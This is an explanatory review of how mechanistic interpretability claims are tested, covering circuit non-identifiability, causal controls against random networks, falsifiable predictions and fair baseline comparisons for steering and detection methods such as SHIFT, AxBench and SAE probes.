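Méloux and colleagues asked how often two different circuits both pass. They trained a tiny network, with two layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed. They also looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates that fit the activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

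The team also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that A or B is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether A is on without B or B is on without A. The team looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested every candidate by swapping in activations from other inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms were among the 159 arrangements that passed perfectly, so this evidence could not establish which one the network uses.

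The median number of explanations, or labelled circuits, rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had just one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity. Larger models learn many tasks at once, so they may have less spare capacity per task. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

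The count of 85 somewhat overstates the problem. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and the team tested them only for sufficiency, so also requiring necessity might rule out many of them. That objection does not apply to the 159 arrangements, which passed an intervention test but still correspond to different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest using several criteria together, or accepting that one behaviour can have several explanations if the goal is only to predict or control it.

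### Networks built to have small circuits

Some researchers have tried to reduce the ambiguity by training networks that are easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights (the learned strengths of connections) to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

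The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the model set to its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the team instead ablated only the circuit, performance dropped severely. Together, the two tests were evidence that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary, at least on average.

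The circuit for quotation marks, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, is small enough to describe completely. One channel detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in ordinary models of similar ability.

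Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they examined closely because those circuits looked simple. Their method uses sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They write that some form of causal scrubbing is still necessary for full confidence in their circuits.

A replication by Drori (2026), *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gave more reason for caution. Drori trained similar models on short stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Training on stories would not have taught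 the model the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled this circuit from parts that do other things.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can also succeed on those sentences by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, but this rule fails whenever both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have been using that rule. Yet many of the 77 searches that reached the target score found circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

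Drori's results don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits, because Drori replaced ablated activations with zeros and Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori had switched to zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have been more faithful, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name then needed around 100 nodes. A commenter on the post suggested that such searches go wrong because an algorithm that can remove thousands of components at once can choose ones whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The commenter recommends also testing a circuit while ablating only some of the other components, chosen at random or by an adversary.

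Drori's criticism concerns the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead and reports that many of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

### Moving a computation to another prompt

Ablation can show that an attention head matters for addition without showing that the head tells the model to add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tests the stronger claim by moving the head's activation to a different prompt. Quirke put heads from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through four tests:

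- Does ablating the head damage the task?
- Can a probe read the requested operation from its activation?
- Does restoring the original activation repair the damage?
- Does moving the activation from, say, an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt make the model add?

In Qwen2.5-7B, five heads seemed important for adding and subtracting times of day. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the top-ranked head's activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209.

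A control patch, using an activation from another subtraction prompt, also raised the score, by 1.338. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, and the patch raised the scores of many answers together. Without this control, Quirke could have reported that the head carries the instruction to add.

In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth. They may still contribute to the computation, for example by keeping track of the context. The failures are evidence only against the claim that these heads carry an instruction that works in other prompts.

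Even that conclusion is tentative. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with 25 prompts per task type. The method also has limited sensitivity. A vector already known to carry a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify what to do, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore does not conclude that the models lack a portable instruction.

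### What each method assumes

Each of these failures involves an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for an experiment to single out the claimed cause. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the main ones for each method and want papers to state them. The table puts them in plain words. Causal abstraction matches a network to a simpler algorithm by making corresponding changes to both, as in the second search by Méloux and colleagues.

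| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The circuit includes every pathway that contributes to the behaviour. The patch does not activate a dormant or parallel pathway. The score captures the behaviour the claim is about. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the ones the model itself uses, and not one of many equally good sets. No feature splits into simpler ones. Each feature stands for one concept. Together they include everything that affects the behaviour. |
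| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds up under intervention. The search found a real match and not an artefact of optimisation. |

The GPT-2 experiments violated the first two assumptions for patching. The backup heads were a pathway that the first version of the circuit had missed, and the direction in the MLP layer worked by activating a dormant pathway. The third assumption, about the score, is easy to overlook. Patching along that MLP direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer only 4.2% of the time, so whether the effect counts as strong depends on the score used.

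For SAEs, the doubtful assumption is that the features are the model's own basic units. In 2025, Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. They also found that features of the larger SAE could break down into combinations of simpler ones. Steering with a feature doesn't settle whether it is one of the model's basic units, because a direction can affect the output without being one.

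A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, learns features that stand in for the computation across several layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests it on a toy model whose circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs, so its circuit predicts the model's behaviour correctly but describes the wrong mechanism.

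The two assumptions behind causal abstraction can fail separately. All 159 arrangements in the XOR network passed the intervention tests perfectly, which satisfied the first assumption, but the team still could not tell which arrangement was real. Méloux and colleagues think this is partly because the usual test checks only the neurons that researchers have matched to the algorithm. The full theory of causal abstraction requires researchers to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out.

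## Testing a descriptive claim by prediction and controls

Researchers who only describe a network do not need a task baseline, but they do need to consider rival explanations for their evidence and check that their method doesn't find the same structure where there is none. Interventions alone often fail to rule out a rival explanation, because two explanations can predict the same result for every prompt the researchers tried.

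### Forecasts that could fail

A descriptive claim has predictive success when it leads to a correct, non-trivial forecast of a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues use "prediction" in its scientific sense, for a statement of what should happen under specified conditions, rather than in the usual machine-learning sense of any model output. If the predicted result doesn't happen, that counts against the explanation. To test a claim this way, researchers derive a forecast from the mechanism they think they have found and write it down before they see any results. They then test it on new prompts, preferably of a different kind from those they started with, and check whether a simpler explanation would lead to the same forecast.

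In an invented example, a model completes "Anna will visit her aunt" with "tomorrow" and "Anna visited her aunt" with "yesterday". A team finds an attention head that is active in sentences like the first, and ablating it removes the model's preference for "tomorrow". The team claims that the head represents future time. But all 200 of the team's future sentences contain "will", so a head that only detects this word would have passed the same tests. Another 2,000 such sentences wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, which predict different results only for sentences like the last two in the table.

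| Sentence | If the head represents future time | If the head detects "will" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna will visit her aunt | Active | Active |
| Anna visited her aunt | Quiet | Quiet |
| Anna is going to visit her aunt | Active | Quiet |
| Anna read her uncle's will | Quiet | Active |

The team writes down the forecasts in the middle column and collects 50 sentences of each new kind. The head is active in 47 of the "going to" sentences and in 4 of those about inheritance, roughly the reverse of what a word detector would do. These results would still fit a head that detects a list of phrases, including "going to". To test that, the team could try "Anna visits her aunt once term ends". Someone could add another phrase to the list after each test, but the list would keep growing while the claim about future time stayed the same. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*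 (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) links understanding to this kind of compression: a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers and lets people predict new ones.

Writing the forecast down matters because otherwise, if the head had been inactive in the "going to" sentences, the team could have kept its claim by pointing out that "is going to" is grammatically a present tense. Lee and colleagues see a similar risk in research on the geometry of activations. Researchers could measure the angle between two concepts, the distance between them or the number of dimensions they occupy. Each measure implies different forecasts about when the model will fail, so anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the failures can probably find one that fits them.

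The team predicted the head's behavior as well as the word the model would write. This is a stronger test than predicting the word alone, because two quite different computations can produce the same word. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's.

Anyone can find out what a model does with a prompt by running it, but predicting the result first tests an explanation of the model's behavior. A prediction can also help people choose which prompts to run. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors, and researchers who have never thought about gender bias. If these researchers found that the model's features for profession and gender were entangled, they could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had noticed a problem.

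### Correct forecasts from the wrong cause

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks where several rules fit the training data. Models could therefore answer perfectly on familiar data and still follow different rules on unfamiliar data. The team looked at each model's attention patterns, which show where in the text its attention heads take information from. The patterns on familiar data alone were enough to predict which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar data.

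The correct forecasts support the claim that models with this attention pattern tend to follow this rule. However, ablations showed that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. Similarly, a fire engine outside a house is a good sign of a fire, but sending it away would not put the fire out. A claim that the pattern produces the rule would therefore need causal validation as well.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) predicts whether a model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly by checking whether the model is using the same causal mechanism that earlier interventions identified on familiar inputs. The study compares this approach with existing methods on five tasks. The comparison matters for the descriptive claim because, if a method that used no information about the mechanism predicted errors equally well, the predictions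 would be little evidence for the mechanism.

### Three standards and four methods

Lee and colleagues want interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they connect each standard to a use. Repairing a known fault requires a claim that a targeted test could refute, finding bad reasoning behind acceptable answers requires a method that finds the same mechanism on every run, and anticipating unknown faults requires predictions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models, networks trained to identify concepts chosen by experts and to base their answers on those concepts.

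| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. SAEs get a low mark for reproducibility because evidence suggests that their features depend on their training data. In one 2024 case, a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

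These ratings are judgments based on earlier papers, and some are debatable. Li and colleagues made successful predictions from attention patterns, which is hard to reconcile with a "no", although Lee and colleagues may have had only heat maps of attention in mind. The "yes" for the reproducibility of probes looks generous, because when Emneby and colleagues removed the regularisation from their birth-year probe, they got a direction with no effect on the model's answers. It might be better to apply the standards to individual claims, since a probe can produce a vague claim or a precise one.

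*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a measure of reproducibility that regulators could use without deciding which analysis is right. Anyone who submits a claim about a circuit would list every analysis choice that a competent analyst could defend, such as how to ablate components, then run all the combinations and report the largest share that lead to the same claim. If that share is 62 out of 100, the claim fails at a tolerance of 10%, which requires 90.

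The paper's evidence that circuit claims fail this test comes from one model and one task. Its replication is an example of fixing a test in advance, because the paper commits to 924 combinations on a second model before running any of them. Even if a high share of the combinations supported a claim, that would not prove it, because all the analyses could make the same mistake. For example, if every combination used only sentences with "will", they might all support the claim that the head represents future time.

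### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two kinds of null control. In the first, they randomised an image network's weights in stages, from the output back to the input. Inception v3, an image classifier, took 17 stages. In the second, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but could only guess on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

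Two popular kinds of saliency map, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, did not change however much of the network was randomised. Two others, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should. A third group, which included integrated gradients, would have misled anyone who only looked at the maps, because the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. But the correlation between the old and new maps, which took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the network's answer, had dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Methods in this group roughly multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value, so the shape of the input image stays visible whatever the network has learned.

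A method that fails this test is useless for finding faults in a particular network. Passing this test shows only that a method's maps depend on what the network learned, and the maps could still highlight the wrong parts of the image.

Heap and colleagues ran the same check on SAEs and found that the gap between trained and random language models in automatic scores for feature descriptions depended on model size. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, based on 100 features from each SAE. The gap was wider in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters.

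The scores fell to nearly chance in a further control, where the team replaced each word with new random noise every time it occurred. The random networks in the main experiment therefore seem to have preserved some information about the words that the noise destroyed.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the input to a layer is a combination of a few features out of a large set. If z lists how active each feature is (mostly zeros) and the columns of D are the features' directions, the input is x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns this into

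Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, but in new directions. An SAE could find them even though W contains nothing the network learned. This calculation leaves out some of what real layers do, and experiments on toy networks suggested that random layers may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparse structure or adding it matters more.

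### How random is a random baseline?

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. The team built three baselines. In one the encoder kept its random starting weights throughout training, and in another the decoder did. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions could move during training, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they started. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

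The soft-frozen version came closest to fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn about 37 degrees from its starting point. A random direction that starts at right angles to a real feature and turns that far towards it reaches a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about a feature's direction, and its encoder is free to learn too.

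The stricter baselines did worse on some measures. One type of SAE reproduced 85% of the variation in the activations when fully trained, 79% when soft-frozen, and only about 60% with a fully frozen encoder or decoder. Another type scored 0.72 to 0.74 on editing facts when fully trained and 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder. But the frozen-decoder version matched the fully trained one at picking out concepts, such as the topic of a news story, with a single feature. Both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. Some of the tens of thousands of features in an SAE will fit a concept by chance.

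Reconstruction and editing scores therefore reflect some learning, though less than their users assumed, and the single-feature test reflects almost none. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that a new kind of SAE should beat these baselines by a wide margin before anyone treats its scores as evidence of real features.

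### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) similarly ran 300 film reviews through a copy of BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. They found several patterns in its activations that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe also classified the reviews better than chance.

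They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug in a trial. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should then report how uncertain it is and test it against other explanations. If several explanations fit equally well, as in the tiny XOR networks that some of the same researchers had studied, the reported uncertainty should be large.

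The simplest version of the test compares the trained network with random copies of it. Researchers run the same analysis on each copy and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 20 random copies of BERT. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. The random copies probably preserve enough information about which words a review contains for a probe to learn that "awful" signals a negative review. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers.

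The negative result for sentiment is weaker than it looks. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy. The advantage over the copies also grew in the later layers, so more copies might have made some of those layers significant. Correcting for testing many layers, which the salmon study showed is necessary, would require more copies anyway. For BERT's 12 layers, the standard correction would lower the threshold to about 0.004, which requires at least 239 copies to reach.

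Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Méloux and colleagues that explanations must be falsifiable, but disagree about what an explanation should match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a network's internal steps contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers should try to recover it. Méloux and colleagues think no single explanation is correct, because the right one depends on what people want to predict or control. Even on this view, researchers can't choose freely among explanations. Once they have fixed the questions, the forms an explanation can take and the measure of error, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact.

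### A chip with a known answer

Besides running a method on random networks, where there is nothing to find, researchers can try it on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early computers such as the Apple I. Engineers know what every part of it does. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing one of the other 385 stopped only some of the games, and in some cases only Donkey Kong.

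A researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The causal evidence would have been sound, since the game does fail without them, but the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that this game happened to need. Testing predictions on other programs could have exposed the mistake. Removing a transistor used only for Donkey Kong should not affect any other program, whereas removing part of an adder should affect a program that only adds. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

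Their other tools gave both true and false results. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none had any direct connection with it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly found that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator, where results collect, but for one game it missed the equally real influence of the accumulator on the registers. Without already knowing how the chip worked, nobody could have told which of these results to believe.

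Still, a method's score on a chip may be a poor guide to how well it would work on a neural network. People designed the chip in modules from one type of transistor, while a network's parts come from training and often compensate for one another. Jonas and Kording are themselves cautious about generalising from the chip to the brain. Researchers would like to test methods on neural networks whose algorithms they already know. But they can't be sure which algorithm a network learned if they train it in the usual way, and if they force it to learn a particular one, it may no longer resemble the networks they care about.

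Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, combined about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, although those three still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, the best type recovered only 43% and the others 7 to 9%. A researcher who ran only the easier test would have greatly overestimated the best type. Even in the harder test, features occurred independently of each other, which they do not in real networks.

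### How many controls are enough

No single control rules out every alternative explanation, and the researchers who propose controls mostly say so. Adebayo and colleagues note that they tried only two of many possible kinds of randomisation. Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". A trained head could clear that bar whether it detects particular words or represents future time, so the control doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

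The right control depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues used a different one to test whether Pythia-160m, another small language model, represents where places are. They kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each token, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some information about location. If the team had compared the model with a fully random network, they would have attributed that information to the model as a whole. Keeping the embeddings fixed let them test whether the later layers added any information, and by the final layers they had.

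A sceptic can always think of another control, so no descriptive paper would ever be finished if researchers had to run them all. Joshi and colleagues instead ask researchers to state what level of causal claim they are making, name the explanations their evidence can't distinguish, and say how far their results extend. They value a paper that does this above one that makes bolder claims from the same evidence. The team with the future-time head could then report that, in the kinds of English sentences it tested, the head responds to future time and not just to the word "will". It would add that the head might instead be detecting a longer list of phrases.

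## Testing claims about detection and steering

To test whether an interpretability tool is useful, researchers try it on a downstream task, which is a task whose goal doesn't refer to interpretability. Making a chatbot more honest is a downstream task, because someone who had never heard of interpretability could want it and check the result, but finding the circuit the chatbot uses for addition is not, since only an interpretability method could do it. The definition comes from Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic. He wants more interpretability researchers to show that their methods beat other methods on downstream tasks, partly because he thinks this helps confirm the insight behind a method.

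### What makes a comparison fair

Under Marks's rule, every method gets the same access to the model and the same data, and the interpretability method has to beat the best existing alternative, even if its developers don't know about that alternative. Suppose a team builds an honesty vector from 200 labelled answers. The team should compare the vector with an instruction to be honest, a prompt that includes some of the 200 answers as examples, and fine-tuning on those answers. If the team tried only the instruction, part of the vector's advantage might come from the labelled answers, which the instruction doesn't use.

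Marks calls a contest a "fair fight" when the researchers set the terms of the problem, including which data exist, and every method has to work within them. In a "no holds barred" contest, competitors can solve the problem any way they like, such as by collecting better data. His last category is use "in the wild", on a problem that people really have. Marks asks only for fair fights, and is happy with toy tasks.

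When a tool outperforms the alternatives in a fair comparison, the result supports claims about its usefulness only under the same restrictions. If a method wins because nobody is allowed to collect more data, a company that can easily collect more learns little from the result about whether to use the method.

Equal access can be hard to arrange. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* objects that an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, gave a large budget to a method that only prompts the model, but gave the auditor using SAEs results on just 50 fixed prompts. Pando gives every method the same inputs, which makes the scores easier to compare but removes the freedom to choose new prompts, a large part of what makes prompting useful.

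### Measuring the gain

The number that matters for a tool claim is the difference between two scores:

gain = method's score − best baseline's score, with equal resources

A hypothetical detector reads a model's activations and flags messages asking for help with fraud. It classifies 91% of 1,000 test messages correctly. An earlier interpretability method gets 84%, and an ordinary probe trained on the same examples gets 93%.

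Gain over the earlier method: 0.91 − 0.84 = 0.07

Gain over the best baseline: 0.91 − 0.93 = −0.02

The team could truthfully report a seven-point improvement on previous work, which might interest people developing similar methods. But the probe is the better choice for catching fraud.

The probe counts as a baseline even though it, too, reads activations. Marks reserves the word "interpretability" for techniques that rely on human understanding of what happens inside the model, so a probe that serves only as a classifier doesn't qualify. Other researchers use the word more broadly. The engineer can ignore this dispute because the probe is available under either definition.

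The team also has to report how uncertain the difference is. The two detectors agree on most messages, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the messages that only one of them gets right. Suppose that, of the 1,000 messages, the probe alone is right on 40 and the new detector alone on 20. The standard error of the difference is about √60 / 1,000, or 0.008, which gives a 95% interval from −0.035 to −0.005. With only 200 messages and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.054 to 0.014, so the team could not tell which detector was better.

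The side effects of tools and the resources they need can change which one to choose. If the new detector raised half as many false alarms as the probe, a bank with millions of honest customers might prefer it despite its lower accuracy. But if the detector also needed an SAE that took weeks to train, the bank might still choose the probe. The usual side effect of steering is damage to the rest of the model's output.

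### Removing a gender cue

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) sets up a fair comparison of methods for correcting a classifier that learns the wrong thing. The classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so it can succeed in training by learning gender. The test data contain equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Most remedies for a misleading cue need some labelled examples that break the pattern, such as female professors, but this task forbids the use of such examples.

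The team's method, SHIFT, first finds the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answers. A person then reads texts that activate each feature and judges whether the feature is relevant to the job. The team ablates the irrelevant features and can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the team found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant.

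The team could think of only one baseline that fit the rules: concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of chosen concepts. SHIFT with retraining beat it by 9.8 percentage points.

In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, Tim Hua later tried a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a probe on the remaining text. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test data, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy of the four.

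| Method | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Deleting gendered words, probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Deleting gendered words, probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT scores 0.6 points lower than word deletion at layer 1. SHIFT with retraining is still 6.6 points ahead of word deletion at layer 4, where the SHIFT classifier reads the model. Nothing in the task requires layer 4, so word deletion's better result, at layer 1, should count, provided that nobody chose the layer by looking at scores on the balanced data, which depend on labels that SHIFT was not allowed to use.

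Hua also found that much of SHIFT's own effect came from features tied to individual words. Ablating only the 10 features in the token embeddings gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when ablating only the other 45.

Marks agreed that simpler methods could match SHIFT here with the same resources. He thought the experiment still showed that SHIFT works as intended, since the ablations removed enough information about gender to change what the classifier learned, but no longer showed that SHIFT beats the alternatives. He also worried that SHIFT might be a roundabout way of deleting words, which would fail wherever deleting words fails. SHIFT does keep one advantage over deleting words, because it can reveal a misleading cue that nobody had noticed, while a person has to know about the cue before deleting the words that carry it.

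Hua blames the dataset more than the method, and suggests trying SHIFT on problems where single words reveal little, such as detecting deception. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the biography task to compare a new method, CircuitLasso, with SHIFT. It reports similar accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. That result is useful to someone who wants to use SHIFT, but it can't show that either method is worth using on these biographies, where deleting a few words works as well.

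### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include the concept in its answers. The 500 concepts came from a public list of labelled SAE features for Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. Another language model wrote the half that included the concept, and the other half were ordinary answers from the Gemma model, reused for every concept.

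To score steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent answer full of the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the user's question gets 2 for including the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and its overall score is 0. The scoring therefore penalizes side effects, which matters because stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions with every method tested. The team chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half.

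The table gives averages for some of the methods. Detection is measured by AUROC, and the steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (the team's new method) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
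| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

A difference-in-means vector is the simplest kind of steering vector. Researchers average the activations over texts with a concept and subtract the average over texts without it.

The new method, ReFT-r1, is a real case of the pattern in the fraud example. It beat the next best steering vector by 0.304 but scored 0.351 below prompting. Wu and colleagues report both comparisons and call the results "sobering evidence of the current limitations of steering techniques".

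A method can detect concepts well but steer very poorly. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse than SAE features at steering. Using the training examples to pick a better SAE feature for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but lowered the steering score from 0.165 to 0.157. A claim that a method both detects and steers therefore needs a separate comparison for each task.

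The detection scores warrant some caution because counting words, without access to any model's activations, scored 0.914. Texts that a language model writes about a concept on request tend to use predictable words. The best method beat word counts by less than 0.03, so this part of the benchmark provides little evidence about how well the methods would find concepts that people express indirectly.

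Wu and colleagues also concede that the SAEs' poor results are partly due to the feature labels. A language model wrote these labels, which tend to focus on particular words. If a feature responds to something other than what its label describes, a researcher who steers with it will get the wrong concept.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, put on their own posts, such as "baseball". For each site, they filtered out rare tags and features unlikely to affect the output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several sites, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though it still scored below prompting.

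The labels clearly mattered, but the comparison with LoRA is generous to feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's score on the original concepts instead of rerunning it on their own topics. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels, and LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected features that matched their labels well, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs. The result is therefore more encouraging for someone who can use any steerable topic than for someone who needs a particular one.

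Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. That might explain why steering does worse, but a user who wants answers about baseball has no reason to give up the benefit of that training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this for practical purposes and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that is less useful in production. They think its value is in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the right label.

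### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

A probe normally uses every number in an activation, but an SAE probe uses the SAE's features, often just a few of them. If the features match real concepts, an SAE probe might need less training data or rely less on accidental patterns in the data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAE probes have an advantage where ordinary probes should struggle, such as with few training examples, many wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but not consistently. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team describes these results as "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months earlier.

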